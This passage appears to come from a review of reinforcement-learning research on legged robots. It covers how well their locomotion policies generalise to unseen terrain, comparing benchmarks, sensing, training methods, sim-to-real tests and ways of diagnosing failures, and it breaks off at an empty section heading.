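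The envelopes show the same thing. The highest upward step in easy randomisation is 0.5 cm, yet Go1's policies pass steps of 3.5 cm, seven times as high. They also pass upward slopes of 16.5° after training on slopes of at most 1.8°. This is the benchmark's clearest evidence of parameter extrapolation, although the tests are not labelled out-of-distribution. Passing them may not take much skill, because a four-legged robot that lifts its feet a few centimetres on every stride will clear low steps anyway, and the short success distance keeps the climb brief.

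### Why full-range randomisation did badly

Gentle test levels can't be the whole reason for full-range randomisation's poor scores, because it also did badly at full difficulty, where the test levels come from its own training distribution. On Go1 it solved 3.9% of the full-difficulty levels, against 19.1% for the terrain curriculum and 13.2% for easy randomisation, which trained on levels a tenth as hard.

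The likely cause is that the robots failed too often to learn much. At a success rate of 3.9%, the learnability score is 0.037, about a seventh of its maximum, and it must have been lower when training began. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* gives the same reason for using a curriculum, reporting that without one, robots on complex terrain fail early and never discover the movements they need. Its curriculum raised success by 56.3% over direct training. Under full-range randomisation, Go1's policies learned basic walking but lacked skill on uneven terrain. Their success rate on flat ground was 65.7%, compared with 69.3% for easy randomisation.

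Two comparisons support this explanation. The first is with PLR, which draws new levels from the same full range but returns to the more useful ones. It beat full-range randomisation by 11 points on Go1's random levels and by nearly 13 on Barkour's, with about a fifth fewer training steps because it spends the rest scoring new levels. The second is between robots. The researchers set the generator's ranges using W01-TEK, which can handle many full-difficulty levels. On that robot, full-range randomisation solved 36.0% of these levels and easy randomisation solved 37.8%, so an easy start brings little benefit when a robot often succeeds on hard levels. It doesn't help when a robot hardly ever succeeds either, as with Spot, where both methods solved at most 0.2%.

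More training might also narrow the gap. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising after a billion steps, so the rankings may change with more training.

Easy levels alone are not enough for the suite, however. Mixed randomisation beat easy randomisation on the suite for all five robots, by 3.1 to 5.9 points. It did worse on random levels for four of them, though by less than half a point on W01-TEK and Go1. The two methods differ only in how hard their levels are, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons in the benchmark. Robots seem to need gentle ground to get started and some larger obstacles to cope with the suite. The terrain curriculum provides both, which may help explain why it is in more of the 20 top groups than any other method.

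### Do other studies agree?

*Watch Your Step* found much closer agreement between the two kinds of score. It compared six ways of giving a simulated humanoid robot information about the ground, with five seeds each and 1,000 attempts per terrain. Its new method predicts the next two footholds and shows the policy only the ground around them. Success here means the share of the commanded distance that the robot covered:

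| What the policy receives | Training terrain | Unseen terrain | Falls on unseen terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground around the predicted footholds | 84.6% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| Whole map, through a network that weighs its parts | 84.3% | 83.6% | 5.5% |
| Whole map, through an image-processing network | 81.9% | 78.5% | 13.3% |
| Whole map, unprocessed | 81.6% | 80.8% | 6.2% |
| Ground around the current feet | 80.2% | 78.6% | 9.2% |
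| A patch in the direction of travel | 77.6% | 71.8% | 13.8% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is 0.77, and the two best methods swap places by a margin of less than a point. All six methods used the same training terrain and curriculum. That may be why their rankings agree better than those of the methods on Go1 and Barkour, whose training levels differed greatly.

The averages also hide differences between terrains. On terrain with 35 cm gaps, the foothold method covered 77.7% of the distance and its closest rival 69.8%. On scattered pallets, the rival covered 87.1% and the foothold method 81.0%, so the two differences largely cancel out in the average. The two methods in the middle of the table differ by only 0.3 points on training terrain, but on unseen terrain one falls more than twice as often as the other. The unseen set also overlaps with the training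 set, because its random ground has heights of 5 to 15 cm and training included heights up to 10 cm.

Other results are less reassuring, especially where every method scores close to the maximum in training, because those scores can't be used to rank the methods. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) compared three network designs on a simulated ANYmal-D. All three did very well on the training terrain. On four unseen courses, a mixture of experts, which blends the outputs of several sub-networks, did very poorly. An earlier attention-based design handled sparse footholds but had difficulty when a course mixed different types of terrain. Only the new design was reliable on all four.

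A mixture of experts can still succeed on new terrain, however. In *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), one that also received information about the terrain succeeded in 73.3% of attempts on an unseen type with discrete obstacles. The best competing method that could run on a real robot succeeded in 53.3%, and a single policy trained to imitate several specialists in 11.1%. With 45 attempts per terrain, the 20-point lead over the best competing method is only about two standard errors. Every method scored close to the maximum on rough ground, which was also held out from training, so a held-out test can be just as uninformative as a training score if it is too easy.

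The same pattern appears when the terrain's shape stays familiar but the way it is simulated changes. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trained robots in several kinds of ground simulation to retreat when the ground gives way. Each set of policies succeeded about 90% of the time in the kind of simulation it was trained in. Success was lower in a particle-based simulation that none had trained in. The policies trained with the paper's new ground model did best there, averaging more than 80%.

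Variety in training terrain may matter more for success on held-out terrain than the training score. *ViSiR-Parkour* trained three policies on 9, 18 and 37 types of terrain, for 10,000 iterations each, and success on unseen types and combinations rose with the number of training types. Comparing their training scores would be misleading, because the policy trained on only nine types has the easiest training task.

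## How far do current legged robots generalise to unseen terrain?

Current legged robots can cross many kinds of terrain they weren't trained on, but they fail more often there. In recent simulated tests, the drop in success rate ranges from 1.5 percentage points for a humanoid on waves, gaps and pallets to about 35 points for a four-legged robot on unfamiliar stones, beams and rings. Evidence from real robots is much more limited because few papers report the number of attempts.

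### From hurdles to natural ground

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) argues that varied terrain can produce robust movement without carefully designed rewards. Heess and colleagues trained a two-dimensional walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid in simulation, on courses with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps and platforms. Each episode used a new course, and the main reward was for forward speed. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. Agents trained on hurdles also tended to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, such as slopes, than agents trained on flat ground. Heess and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in a narrow setting may find a peculiar solution that works only there, and that variety makes such solutions less rewarding.

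In 2020, Lee and colleagues trained a blind ANYmal robot on only three kinds of simulated terrain, and the real robot could then walk on natural ground. A year later, Siekmann and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer, as their blind two-legged robot, Cassie, could climb real stairs only if its training terrain had included stairs.

A blind robot can discover a gap only by stepping into it, so most of the recent work on gaps and stepping stones uses robots that sense the ground ahead.

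### How much does success drop?

*Watch Your Step* reports that average success fell only from 84.6% to 83.1% on unseen terrain for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, whose controller receives terrain data only for the ground around its predicted footholds. Falls rose from 3.3% to 5.2% of episodes. The training terrain included stepping stones, stairs, boxes and slopes, while the unseen terrain consisted of long waves, tall narrow blocks, rougher random ground, 35 cm gaps and pallets.

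The falls are less reassuring than the success score. "Success" is again the share of the commanded distance that the robot covers, so a robot that should walk 10 m and covers 8.5 m without falling scores 85%. On training terrain, falls can explain at most 3.3 of the 15.4 points missing from a perfect score, so most of the shortfall comes from robots that stayed upright but didn't follow the commanded speed exactly. On unseen terrain, the score dropped by only another 1.5 points, but the robot fell more than one and a half times as often.

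*ViSiR-Parkour* found a much larger drop with a simulated Unitree A2, a four-legged robot with two stereo cameras. The robot trained on 37 types of terrain and on courses that combined them. The unseen types were irregular stepping stones, short beams that jut out from alternating sides, stacked pallets and stacked rings. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot crossed the whole 8 m course within 30 seconds. Over 11,400 attempts, the success rates were:

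| Terrain | Single type | Combination of types |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 38.3% |

The unseen combinations pair two of the four unseen types, with a gap or a change of height between them. They are difficult partly because the robot has to get past two hard terrains in one attempt. If each part were as hard as a full single-type course, and success on one did not affect success on the other, the robot would pass both at most 0.669² ≈ 45% of the time. If each part were half as long, the expected rate could be as high as 67%. The observed 38.3% is below both figures, which suggests that moving from one terrain to the next also causes failures.

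*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* describes the same problem in ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot. The robot's controller, AME-2, failed mostly when switching from one skill to another. On one course, the robot had to slow down on stepping stones and then climb a high platform while keeping its hind feet on narrow supports.

The size of the drop on unseen terrain depends on the terrain as much as on the robot, so the G1 and A2 results don't mean that the humanoid generalises better. Some of the humanoid's unseen terrain was fairly gentle, while all four unseen types in the A2 test restricted where the feet could go. Even on pallets, which it had never encountered, the humanoid covered 81.0% of the commanded distance, compared with 80.2% on the stepping stones from its training.

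### Stairs and gaps beyond the training range

Parameter extrapolation is easier to interpret, because the test terrain differs from training in a known way. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* trained a G1 on steps 12 to 16 cm high and tested it in simulation on steps of up to 22 cm. A perception network estimates the height and depth of the steps and the robot's angle to them, and classifies the ground as flat, stairs up or stairs down. The policy receives these values instead of a height map. The researchers compared it with MoRE, an earlier vision-based controller:

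| Step height | Within the training range? | Policy given stair measurements | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | Yes | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| 14 cm | Yes | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| 16 cm | Yes | 97.5% | 90.3% |
| 18 cm | No | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| 20 cm | No | 87.6% | 78.8% |
| 22 cm | No | 82.7% | 69.4% |

Neither controller's performance drops sharply at the edge of the training range. MoRE lost 5.5 points between 14 and 16 cm, both within that range, and only 1.8 points between 16 and 18 cm, where the unfamiliar heights begin. Some of the decline must therefore come from higher steps being harder for this robot, whatever its training. A policy trained on 22 cm steps would show how much, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't give the number of attempts at each height, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

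Still, 22 cm is 38% above the training limit, compared with the 10% that Castillo and colleagues tried with the two-legged Digit. Direct measurements may help because the policy can learn how foot height should change with step height, and the same relationship may hold a little beyond the training range. This works only if the measurements are accurate. On two real staircases, with steps of 15 and 17 cm, the average error in step height was 0.9 cm. The method is also specific to stairs, since step height and depth cannot describe a pile of rubble.

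*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) reports even larger extensions beyond the training terrain for the four-legged Unitree Go1. The maximum gap in training was 0.55 m, but the simulated robot galloped across gaps of 0.8 m. It also crossed 0.4 m stairs, 60% higher than any in training. The policy chooses the body height, the foot clearance and the rhythm of each leg, and fixed equations turn these into foot movements. This may make it easier to adapt familiar movements to larger obstacles than if the policy controlled the joints directly. But the evidence is a video, which shows that the robot can cross such a gap but not how often it succeeds.

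### Does more varied training terrain help?

*ViSiR-Parkour* provides the most direct evidence. It trained three policies on 9, 18 and 37 terrain types, and success on unseen terrain rose with the number of types. All three had the same training time, so the policies trained on more types had less practice on each, which makes the improvement more impressive. If the 8,192 simulated robots were spread evenly, there would be about 910 per type with 9 types and 221 with 37.

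However, the experiment trained only one policy for each number of terrain types, so luck in a single training run could affect the result. A larger set of types is also more likely to include one close to the test terrain, such as regular stepping stones, and which types it includes may matter more than how many. These policies also received height readings directly from the simulated ground, with random errors of at most 2 cm. The study did not repeat the comparison with policies that use camera images, as the real robot must.

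Varied training terrain also seems to help the part of the system that senses the ground. AME-2 uses a separate network to turn depth images into a height map, and compares two versions of it. One was trained on the same terrain as the walking policy, and the other was also trained on random ground, stacked boxes and floating boxes. On four unseen courses, the second version had an average loss of 0.046, compared with 0.088 for the first (lower is better). The robot could not cross much of the added terrain, but this network only has to reconstruct shapes, so developers can add variety here without making the walking task harder.

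### The training method matters too

Policies can differ greatly even if they train on the same terrain. Many current methods train in two stages. A *teacher* policy first learns to walk with information taken directly from the simulator, and a *student* policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what the robot's own sensors provide. In *ViSiR-Parkour*, the student also continues to learn from rewards. The researchers compared it with three altered versions and with three earlier methods, all trained on the same terrain:

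| Policy | Success on training terrain | Success on unseen terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3% | 52.6% |
| Student only copies the teacher | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| Copying gradually stops during training | 73.1% | 40.7% |
| Student has no memory | 42.3% | 23.4% |
| Parkour in the Wild | 64.8% | 25.6% |
| START | 54.8% | 19.1% |
| Extreme Parkour | 53.4% | 21.2% |

Without its own rewards, the student lost only 3.3 points on training terrain but 9.8 on unseen terrain. This is probably because the student cannot observe everything its teacher can, so it makes mistakes when copying the teacher on unfamiliar shapes. Rewards allow it to find actions that work with the information it has. AME-2, from an independent group using different robots, also found that a student that only copied its teacher did well on training terrain but generalised poorly.

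Memory made the largest difference. The cameras point forwards and downwards, so a robot without memory has no record of the ground its hind feet are about to step on. The lack of memory also hurt performance on familiar terrain, so the problem isn't specific to generalisation.

The three earlier methods did much worse in both columns. However, *ViSiR-Parkour* had to adapt them to a different robot, and their original developers might have got better results. *ViSiR-Parkour* also uses a curriculum that moves simulated robots to the types of terrain where success is low, so its advantage doesn't come from a single change.

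### What does better sensing add?

On stairs, any information about the ground ahead helps a great deal. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* trained three versions of its controller that differed only in their inputs. On randomly generated stairs, the blind version succeeded 52% of the time, the one with a height map 88%, and the one with direct stair measurements 96%. On irregular outdoor stairs, the rates were 20%, 75% and 93%. The gap between the last two widened from 8 to 18 points, which suggests that the height map was less reliable on unfamiliar stairs. The paper doesn't report the number of outdoor attempts.

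Image quality affects how well real robots cross terrain. *ViSiR-Parkour* tested two policies on a real A2, with five attempts on each of 12 terrains. Both policies had the same teacher and training terrain. The first trained on depth images with artificial noise, then used the noisy depth images from the robot's cameras. It succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts. The second trained on clean images, and on the robot a separate network calculated clean depth images from each pair of camera views. It succeeded in 53 of 60. Both policies crossed the stairs, balance beams and parallel bars every time. The largest difference was on a single column of stepping stones, which the first policy never crossed and the second crossed in four of five attempts. Most of the terrain types were familiar, so the test is better evidence about sensing than about generalisation.

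A perception network can also overfit to its training terrain. AME-2 tested an alternative perception network that builds the height map from memory of earlier readings. In training, obstacles to climb always had nearly flat ground in front of them. On an unseen course, the robot approached a high platform over scattered footholds, and the network predicted solid floor under the robot's feet. The robot stepped into empty space and could not recover.

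Converting images into a height map also discards information. On a parkour course with large obstacles, a student that used depth images directly did slightly better than AME-2's student, which used a height map and sometimes mistook an obstacle for a platform and tried to climb it. AME-2's student did much better on the other three unseen courses, where footholds were scarce.

### How much depends on the network design?

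*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* provides the cleanest comparison of network designs, because all three of its teacher networks trained on the same 12 types of terrain in the same set-up. Each received a height map taken directly from the simulated ground. They then faced four unseen courses:

- irregular stepping stones that could overlap, whereas those in training were well separated
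- a mixture of stones and rotated pallets, followed by a high platform
- a parkour course with a gap, a climb and obstacles larger than those in training
- a realistic pile of debris.

All three designs did well in training, but only AME-2 was reliable on all four courses. The mixture of experts generalised poorly. AME-1, the older attention-based design, handled the irregular stones but struggled on the other courses.

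*Attention* means that the network weights each point on the map by how much it matters for the next movement. In AME-1, these weights depend only on the state of the robot's body. AME-2 also uses a summary of the whole map, so the same raised edge can get a high weight if the robot is about to climb it and a low one if the robot should walk around it. The lack of such a summary would explain why AME-1 had trouble with courses that required several kinds of movement.

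The poor result for the mixture of experts doesn't rule out that design. Wu, Guo and colleagues used one successfully in a blind Unitree Go2 (*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*). Their sub-networks interpret recent readings from the robot's own body, and a single ordinary network then chooses the action. When they used a mixture of experts to choose the actions instead, as in the ANYmal-D comparison, the score in their simulated tests fell slightly, from 0.671 to 0.651, and training became less stable. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the ANYmal-D receives a height map and the Go2 is blind.

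More input can also make a policy worse. *Watch Your Step* placed its simulated humanoid in narrow corridors, where the walls created unfamiliar height readings beside the robot's path. On floors with scattered footholds, the policy that received a map of only the ground around its next footsteps covered 74.2% of the commanded distance, while one that received the whole unprocessed map covered 42.7%. A version of AME-2's attention network reached 71.7%, but each training update took 6.3 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 0.55 seconds on one. On floors with boxes and steps, however, the policy with the whole map did better, covering 93.8% compared with 85.6%.

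None of these studies varied terrain, sensing, training method and network design together, so they can't establish which matters most. They do show that training on varied terrain is not enough without a policy that can make use of it. The three ANYmal-D networks were trained on identical terrain, but only one coped with all the unseen courses.

### Do simulated tests predict results on real robots?

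Nearly all of the figures above come from simulation. A policy that exploits quirks of its training simulator will do worse on a real robot, even on familiar terrain. Wu and colleagues built a set of tests called RoboGauge to detect this before anyone risks a robot. It tests policies trained in one physics simulator, Isaac Gym, in another, MuJoCo.

RoboGauge has seven terrain settings: flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in both directions. All except flat ground have ten levels of difficulty. For each setting and each of nine friction values, the program searches for the highest level *L* that the robot passes in at least 80% of five runs. It also calculates a quality score *Q* between 0 and 1 from measurements such as speed errors, motor power and steadiness. The two are combined as

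$$S = 0.09\,(L - 1) + 0.19\,Q.$$

A robot that reaches level 8 with a quality of 0.7 scores 0.63 + 0.13 = 0.76. Raising quality from the worst possible value to the best adds 0.19 to the score, slightly more than reaching two more levels does. The final score is the average over all terrain settings and friction values.

RoboGauge tests transfer to different physics more than to new terrain structures. The terrain shapes are mostly similar to those used in training. For example, the highest test steps are 23 cm, while training included steps of up to 25.7 cm. The simulator is new, and some of the ground is more slippery than in training, with friction as low as 0.2 in the tests compared with a training minimum of 0.5.

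To check it against reality, Wu and colleagues used a motion-capture system to record a real Go2 on flat ground and on 10 cm stairs. They chose a policy that had done well in training but had transferred badly to the robot. They then compared its measured performance, on scales from 0 to 1, with the values from each simulator. The average errors were:

| Measurement | RoboGauge's error | Training simulator's error |
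|---|---|---|
| Following forward and sideways speed commands | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| Following turning commands | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| Motor power | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Staying within joint limits | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Keeping the body level | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| Smoothness of motor effort | 0.018 | 0.058 |

RoboGauge was closer to the real robot than the training simulator was on five of the six measurements, but its error for forward and sideways speed was about four times as large as the simulator's. Its clearest advantage was in turning. On stairs, the real robot scored 0.27 for following turning commands, while RoboGauge gave 0.25 and the training simulator gave 0.57.

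This is agreement for one policy on easy ground. A developer who has to choose between policies needs to know whether the one with the higher simulated score will also do better on the robot. Wu and colleagues don't calculate this, but they give both kinds of result for four policies, their own and three earlier methods:

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Strong sideways pulls survived | Steps passed on slippery stairs | 30 cm obstacle climbed |
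|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.671 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

RoboGauge ranked the four policies in the same order as the pulling test, and in nearly the same order as the stairs test, where CTS and HIM swapped places. With only four policies, a random ranking would match a given order once in 24 tries on average. The differences between the three earlier methods are also small enough to be chance. RoboGauge identified the best policy, which won all three physical tests by a wide margin, but it's much less clear whether RoboGauge could separate policies of similar quality.

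Physical tests can also give conflicting results. The researchers tried Unitree's built-in controller, for which they give no RoboGauge score. It passed all 85 steps but survived only 5 of the 20 pulls and never climbed the obstacle. A test on stairs alone would not have distinguished it from the new method.

### How many attempts do real robots make?

The obstacle test is unusual because it counts attempts by a real robot on terrain beyond its training range. The obstacle was 30 cm high, and those in training were at most 27.5 cm. Several other recent papers describe more spectacular feats but don't give a success rate for them:

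| Study | Real robot | What it did outside its training terrain | Success count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Go2 | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle | 17 of 20 |
| Bellegarda and Ijspeert | Go1 or Go2 | Crossed a 0.7 m gap | Not given |
| *Watch Your Step* | G1 | Crossed a 0.55 m gap and went down a 0.6 m drop | Not given |
| *ViSiR-Parkour* | A2 | Climbed over a staircase standing upright | Not given |
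| *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* | ANYmal-D | Ran back and forth over a parkour course at up to 2 m/s | Not given |

These demonstrations are still valuable because they prove that the robot's motors and sensors are good enough for the task, which no simulation can do. But a video of one success is compatible with almost any success rate. A robot that crosses a gap half the time needs only two attempts, on average, to produce one. Even a claim of perfect success means little without the number of tests. Wu and colleagues report a 100% success rate in outdoor tests on surfaces such as sand and ice, but not how many tests they ran.

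Small numbers of attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. A robot with a true success rate of 55% has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in five out of five attempts. For the 17 successes in 20 attempts on the obstacle, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 64% to 95%. Researchers have good reasons to keep physical attempts few, since they take time and can damage the robot, but reporting the failures along with the successes would take almost no extra work.

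## What does a failure on unseen terrain reveal?

A robot may fall on an unfamiliar staircase because its legs were too short, its camera missed the step or its policy chose the wrong movement. The fall alone doesn't show which cause was responsible, but further experiments can. Only some of these falls count as brittleness, a sharp loss of performance that a better policy for the same body would avoid.

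### What the failures look like

On stairs, a robot may catch a foot on an edge. The riser stops the foot while the body keeps moving, so the robot pitches forward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, penalise such contacts in simulation. They count a foot as hitting a vertical surface if the horizontal force on it is more than four times the vertical force. Robots can learn to lift a trapped foot over the edge, but *MTAC* (2024) describes this movement as specialised to the stairs where the robot learned it.

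A robot can also put a foot into a gap, which makes its body drop towards that leg. This can happen even if the robot senses the gap, because a small error can make a foot aimed near the edge miss the ground. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* that their simulated robot tended to step near edges to save energy, so they penalised any foot contact within 5 cm of an edge.

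A foot slips when the force along the ground exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the foot into the ground. On a uniform slope of angle θ, a robot can keep its footing only if tan θ is at most μ. If μ is 0.2, the maximum slope is about 11°.

Toppling often follows a correction that comes too late. Once the body's weight moves past its supporting feet, gravity pulls it over faster and faster. In the simplest model, an inverted pendulum with its mass at height *h*, the offset grows roughly as

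$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{t\sqrt{g/h}}.$$

For a small four-legged robot with *h* = 0.3 m, the offset doubles about every 0.12 seconds, so a blind robot that detects a step only on contact has very little time to place another foot.

Finally, a robot may refuse to advance. It doesn't fall, so a count of falls alone would miss this failure.

Researchers also define falls differently. Gilewicz and colleagues say a robot has fallen if its trunk drops below 60% of its standing height or tilts by more than about 66°. Wang and colleagues end a simulated episode if the trunk touches something with a force above 5 newtons or tilts by more than about 86°. A robot sinking to its knees and getting up again could count as a fall under one rule but not the other.

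### Why a walker may stand still

In the two-dimensional BipedalWalker task, a fall costs 100 points and the whole course is worth about 300. Suppose a walker reaches a staircase with *R* points still to earn, and would cross it with probability *p*. Standing still earns nothing more but also avoids the penalty. Ignoring motor effort, trying is better on average only if

$$pR > 100(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{100}{100+R}.$$

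Halfway along the course, *R* is 150 and the walker needs a 40% chance of success. With only 50 points left, it needs 67%.

Training makes standing still even more attractive, because the learning algorithm gives less weight to later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. If the walker earns 0.3 points per step, all its future progress on a long course is worth about 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30 points. Trying is worthwhile against an immediate penalty of 100 only if the chance of success exceeds 77%, and a walker that is still learning will seldom be that reliable.

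This would explain the bracing that Parker-Holder and colleagues suspected in some of their walkers, although *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* doesn't measure it. *Versatile Locomotion Skills for Hexapod Robots* (2024) reports a similar problem with a six-legged robot. When training began with densely packed obstacles, sudden large penalties tended to leave the policy stuck with a poor strategy, so the researchers started with no obstacles and added them gradually.

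Rewards for legged robots often include a bonus for staying upright, which can have the same effect. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), the robot receives one point per time step for surviving, so that it puts survival ahead of following commands in difficult situations. In *TTT-Parkour* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot receives 3 points for staying alive and loses only 0.5 if it stands still when it should walk. Standing still would earn a net reward, but the simulation also ends the episode if the robot stays at the start for more than four seconds.

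### Five possible explanations

The same visible failure can have very different causes. In the table, the encoder is the network that turns camera images into terrain information for the policy.

| Explanation | Example on a staircase | Experiment | Is it brittleness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body cannot do it | The legs cannot reach the next step | Train a specialist on the staircase, or check whether any policy has ever passed it | No |
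| The sensors do not supply the needed information | A blind robot cannot tell where the stairs begin | Train the same kind of policy with the extra information | No, if no policy could cope without it |
| The sensors or encoder misread the terrain | The robot's map shows a 16 cm step as 12 cm high | Replace the sensed terrain with the true height map | Yes, if better processing of the same readings would help |
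| The policy reacts wrongly to correct input | The map is right, but the foot rises only 13 cm | Replay the run and let another policy take over | Yes |
| The agent competently pursues something else | The robot could climb the stairs but walks around them | Block the detour | Not in the usual sense, because the skill is intact |

### Can the body do it?

The most direct test is to train a specialist on the terrain where the general policy failed. Zhu and colleagues did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They scanned 13 real obstacle courses and rebuilt them in simulation. On each course, they compared the general policy with a specialist trained from scratch and one that started from the general policy. These are some of the success rates, each from 3,000 simulated trials:

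| Course | General policy | Specialist from scratch | Fine-tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 98.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| One of the narrow beams | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| One of the stake courses | 3.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Wedges | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Irregular course with several levels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% |

The general policy succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials on nine of the 13 courses, while the fine-tuned specialists succeeded in more than 99% on all 13. The simulated body could therefore complete every course, and the nine failures were due to the general policy's brittleness. Most of the obstacles' individual dimensions were within the training ranges, but the obstacles' shapes and arrangements were new.

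The specialists trained from scratch failed on 11 of the 13 courses after 25,000 rounds of training, but a fine-tuned specialist reached 97% on the wedges after only 100 rounds. Relying on the specialists trained from scratch would have led to the wrong conclusion. A specialist can fail because it never learns the right movement, so it should start from a policy that can already walk.

A specialist's success can also mislead if the simulation makes the task too easy. Wang and colleagues found that using the advertised motor limit of the four-legged Unitree Go2, 45 newton-metres, made their simulation unrealistic during jumps. Results transferred to the robot much better with a limit of 30. The simulated terrain must be accurate too. Zhu and colleagues trained one specialist on a phone scan of a stake course and another on a scan from a depth camera. Both did well in simulation, but on the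 real course the specialist trained on the phone scan failed all five attempts, while the one trained on the depth-camera scan passed four of five.

A check that takes less work is whether any existing policy has ever passed the level. Gilewicz and colleagues had 70 policies for each robot, and every policy made two rounds of four attempts at each level. They counted a level as solvable if any policy passed it at least once in one round, used the other round to score the policies, and then repeated this with the rounds swapped. Using separate rounds prevents the same lucky pass from both making a level count as solvable and raising a policy's score on it.

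Dividing a policy's published success rate on all full-difficulty levels by its rate on the solvable ones gives a rough estimate of the share of levels that were solvable. That share is about 98% for W01-TEK, 89% for Go1, 57% for Barkour and 51% for Go2. A level counts as solvable if it is passed at least once in 280 attempts, so even a level with a true success rate of 1% per attempt would count about 94% of the time.

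The other levels may still be possible, because all 70 policies were blind and used the same learning algorithm. All the Go2 policies failed the gap test, for example, yet the real Go2 in *PROOF* leaps across large gaps using a camera. But some blind Go1 policies could cross narrow gaps, so blindness doesn't fully explain the failures.

### Did the robot perceive the terrain correctly?

If the robot is physically capable of crossing the terrain, researchers can test its perception by giving the unchanged policy the simulator's true height map. Any rise in success points to a problem with sensing. The true map may also include ground that the camera never saw, such as the area behind a high step, so researchers can separate the two causes by correcting the visible part of the map first and then adding the hidden part. The first gain measures how much the robot lost by misreading ground it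 could see, and any further gain measures the effect of the missing information.

A blind policy has no input for a map, so this test requires training a new policy, as in the humanoid stair experiment described earlier.

*PROOF* adapts teacher-student training to limit the damage from misread images. On ordinary terrain, the simulation sometimes removes the height map so that the teacher also learns to walk blind. The student estimates the teacher's terrain information from depth images, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. A small network called a gate scores how reliable the images are, from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the gate closes and the policy walks blind. The gate opens again only at 0.8, which keeps it from switching back and forth.

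When images were badly corrupted, the simulated robot's ability to walk without vision mattered more than its ability to detect the bad images. The full system climbed stairs in 95% of trials. A version without the gate or the uncertainty estimate still succeeded in 73%, because its teacher had been trained to walk without vision. A version whose teacher had no such training succeeded in 0%.

The detector also performs worse out of distribution. It recognised 97% of corrupted time steps when the kind of corruption had been used in training, but only 76% when the images contained unfamiliar stripes or elliptical patches. It raised false alarms on less than 0.5% of clean time steps.

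Wang and colleagues ran 180 trials on a real robot, with disturbances such as a flashlight, a waving mirror and motion blur. The robot failed in seven trials, all on stairs and five with motion blur. But a third of the trials were easy because the robot only had to stand still. The stairs had 15 cm steps, well within the training range, so these trials tested unfamiliar images, not unfamiliar terrain.

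Walking blind keeps a robot from acting on wrong visual information, and it often works well enough on stairs and slopes. But a robot can't leap across a gap without knowing where the far edge is, so the simulated tests with corrupted images left out gaps, beams and high platforms.

### Did the policy choose the wrong movement?

Retraining only one part of a controller can narrow down the fault. In *Generate, Track, Improve*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) built a two-part controller for the G1. A motion generator uses depth images to plan the next 1.24 seconds of movement, and a tracker turns the plan into motor commands. The generator had trouble with unfamiliar tasks, such as jumping onto a box and off again in one run, or climbing stairs between walls. The researchers retrained the generator on this terrain and left the tracker unchanged.

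The robot tried varied plans in simulation, and a second network predicted how well each situation would normally turn out. The generator then learned to imitate the recorded plans, giving each the weight

$$w = \min\left(e^{A/\beta},\,L\right),$$

where *A* measures how much better the plan turned out than predicted, β sets how strongly this affects the weight, and *L* is an upper limit. Without this weighting or some other way to select good plans, the method failed badly, so exposure to the new terrain was not enough.

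Retraining raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points. On one stairs terrain, the share of runs in which the robot used the right kind of movement throughout rose from 0% to about 80%. The body and the tracker had not changed, so neither can explain the failures that disappeared. But the retraining also changed the part of the generator that processes depth images, so the experiment can't show whether the robot had misread the stairs or had read them correctly and chosen the wrong movement.

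The right kind of movement also doesn't guarantee success. After retraining, the robot used it about 80 percentage points more often on that staircase, but its success rate rose by at most 25 points. So the robot must often have crossed with the wrong movement before retraining, failed with the right one afterwards, or both.

Replaying a failed run on a staircase can show when the policy went wrong. A researcher restores the simulation to a moment shortly before the fall and hands control to a specialist policy that can climb the staircase. If the specialist recovers, the fall was still avoidable at that point. If it falls too, the mistake probably came earlier, and the researcher tries again from an earlier moment. Comparing the two policies' actions at the last recoverable moment shows what the original should have done differently, such as lifting a foot higher.

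### Did the agent pursue another goal?

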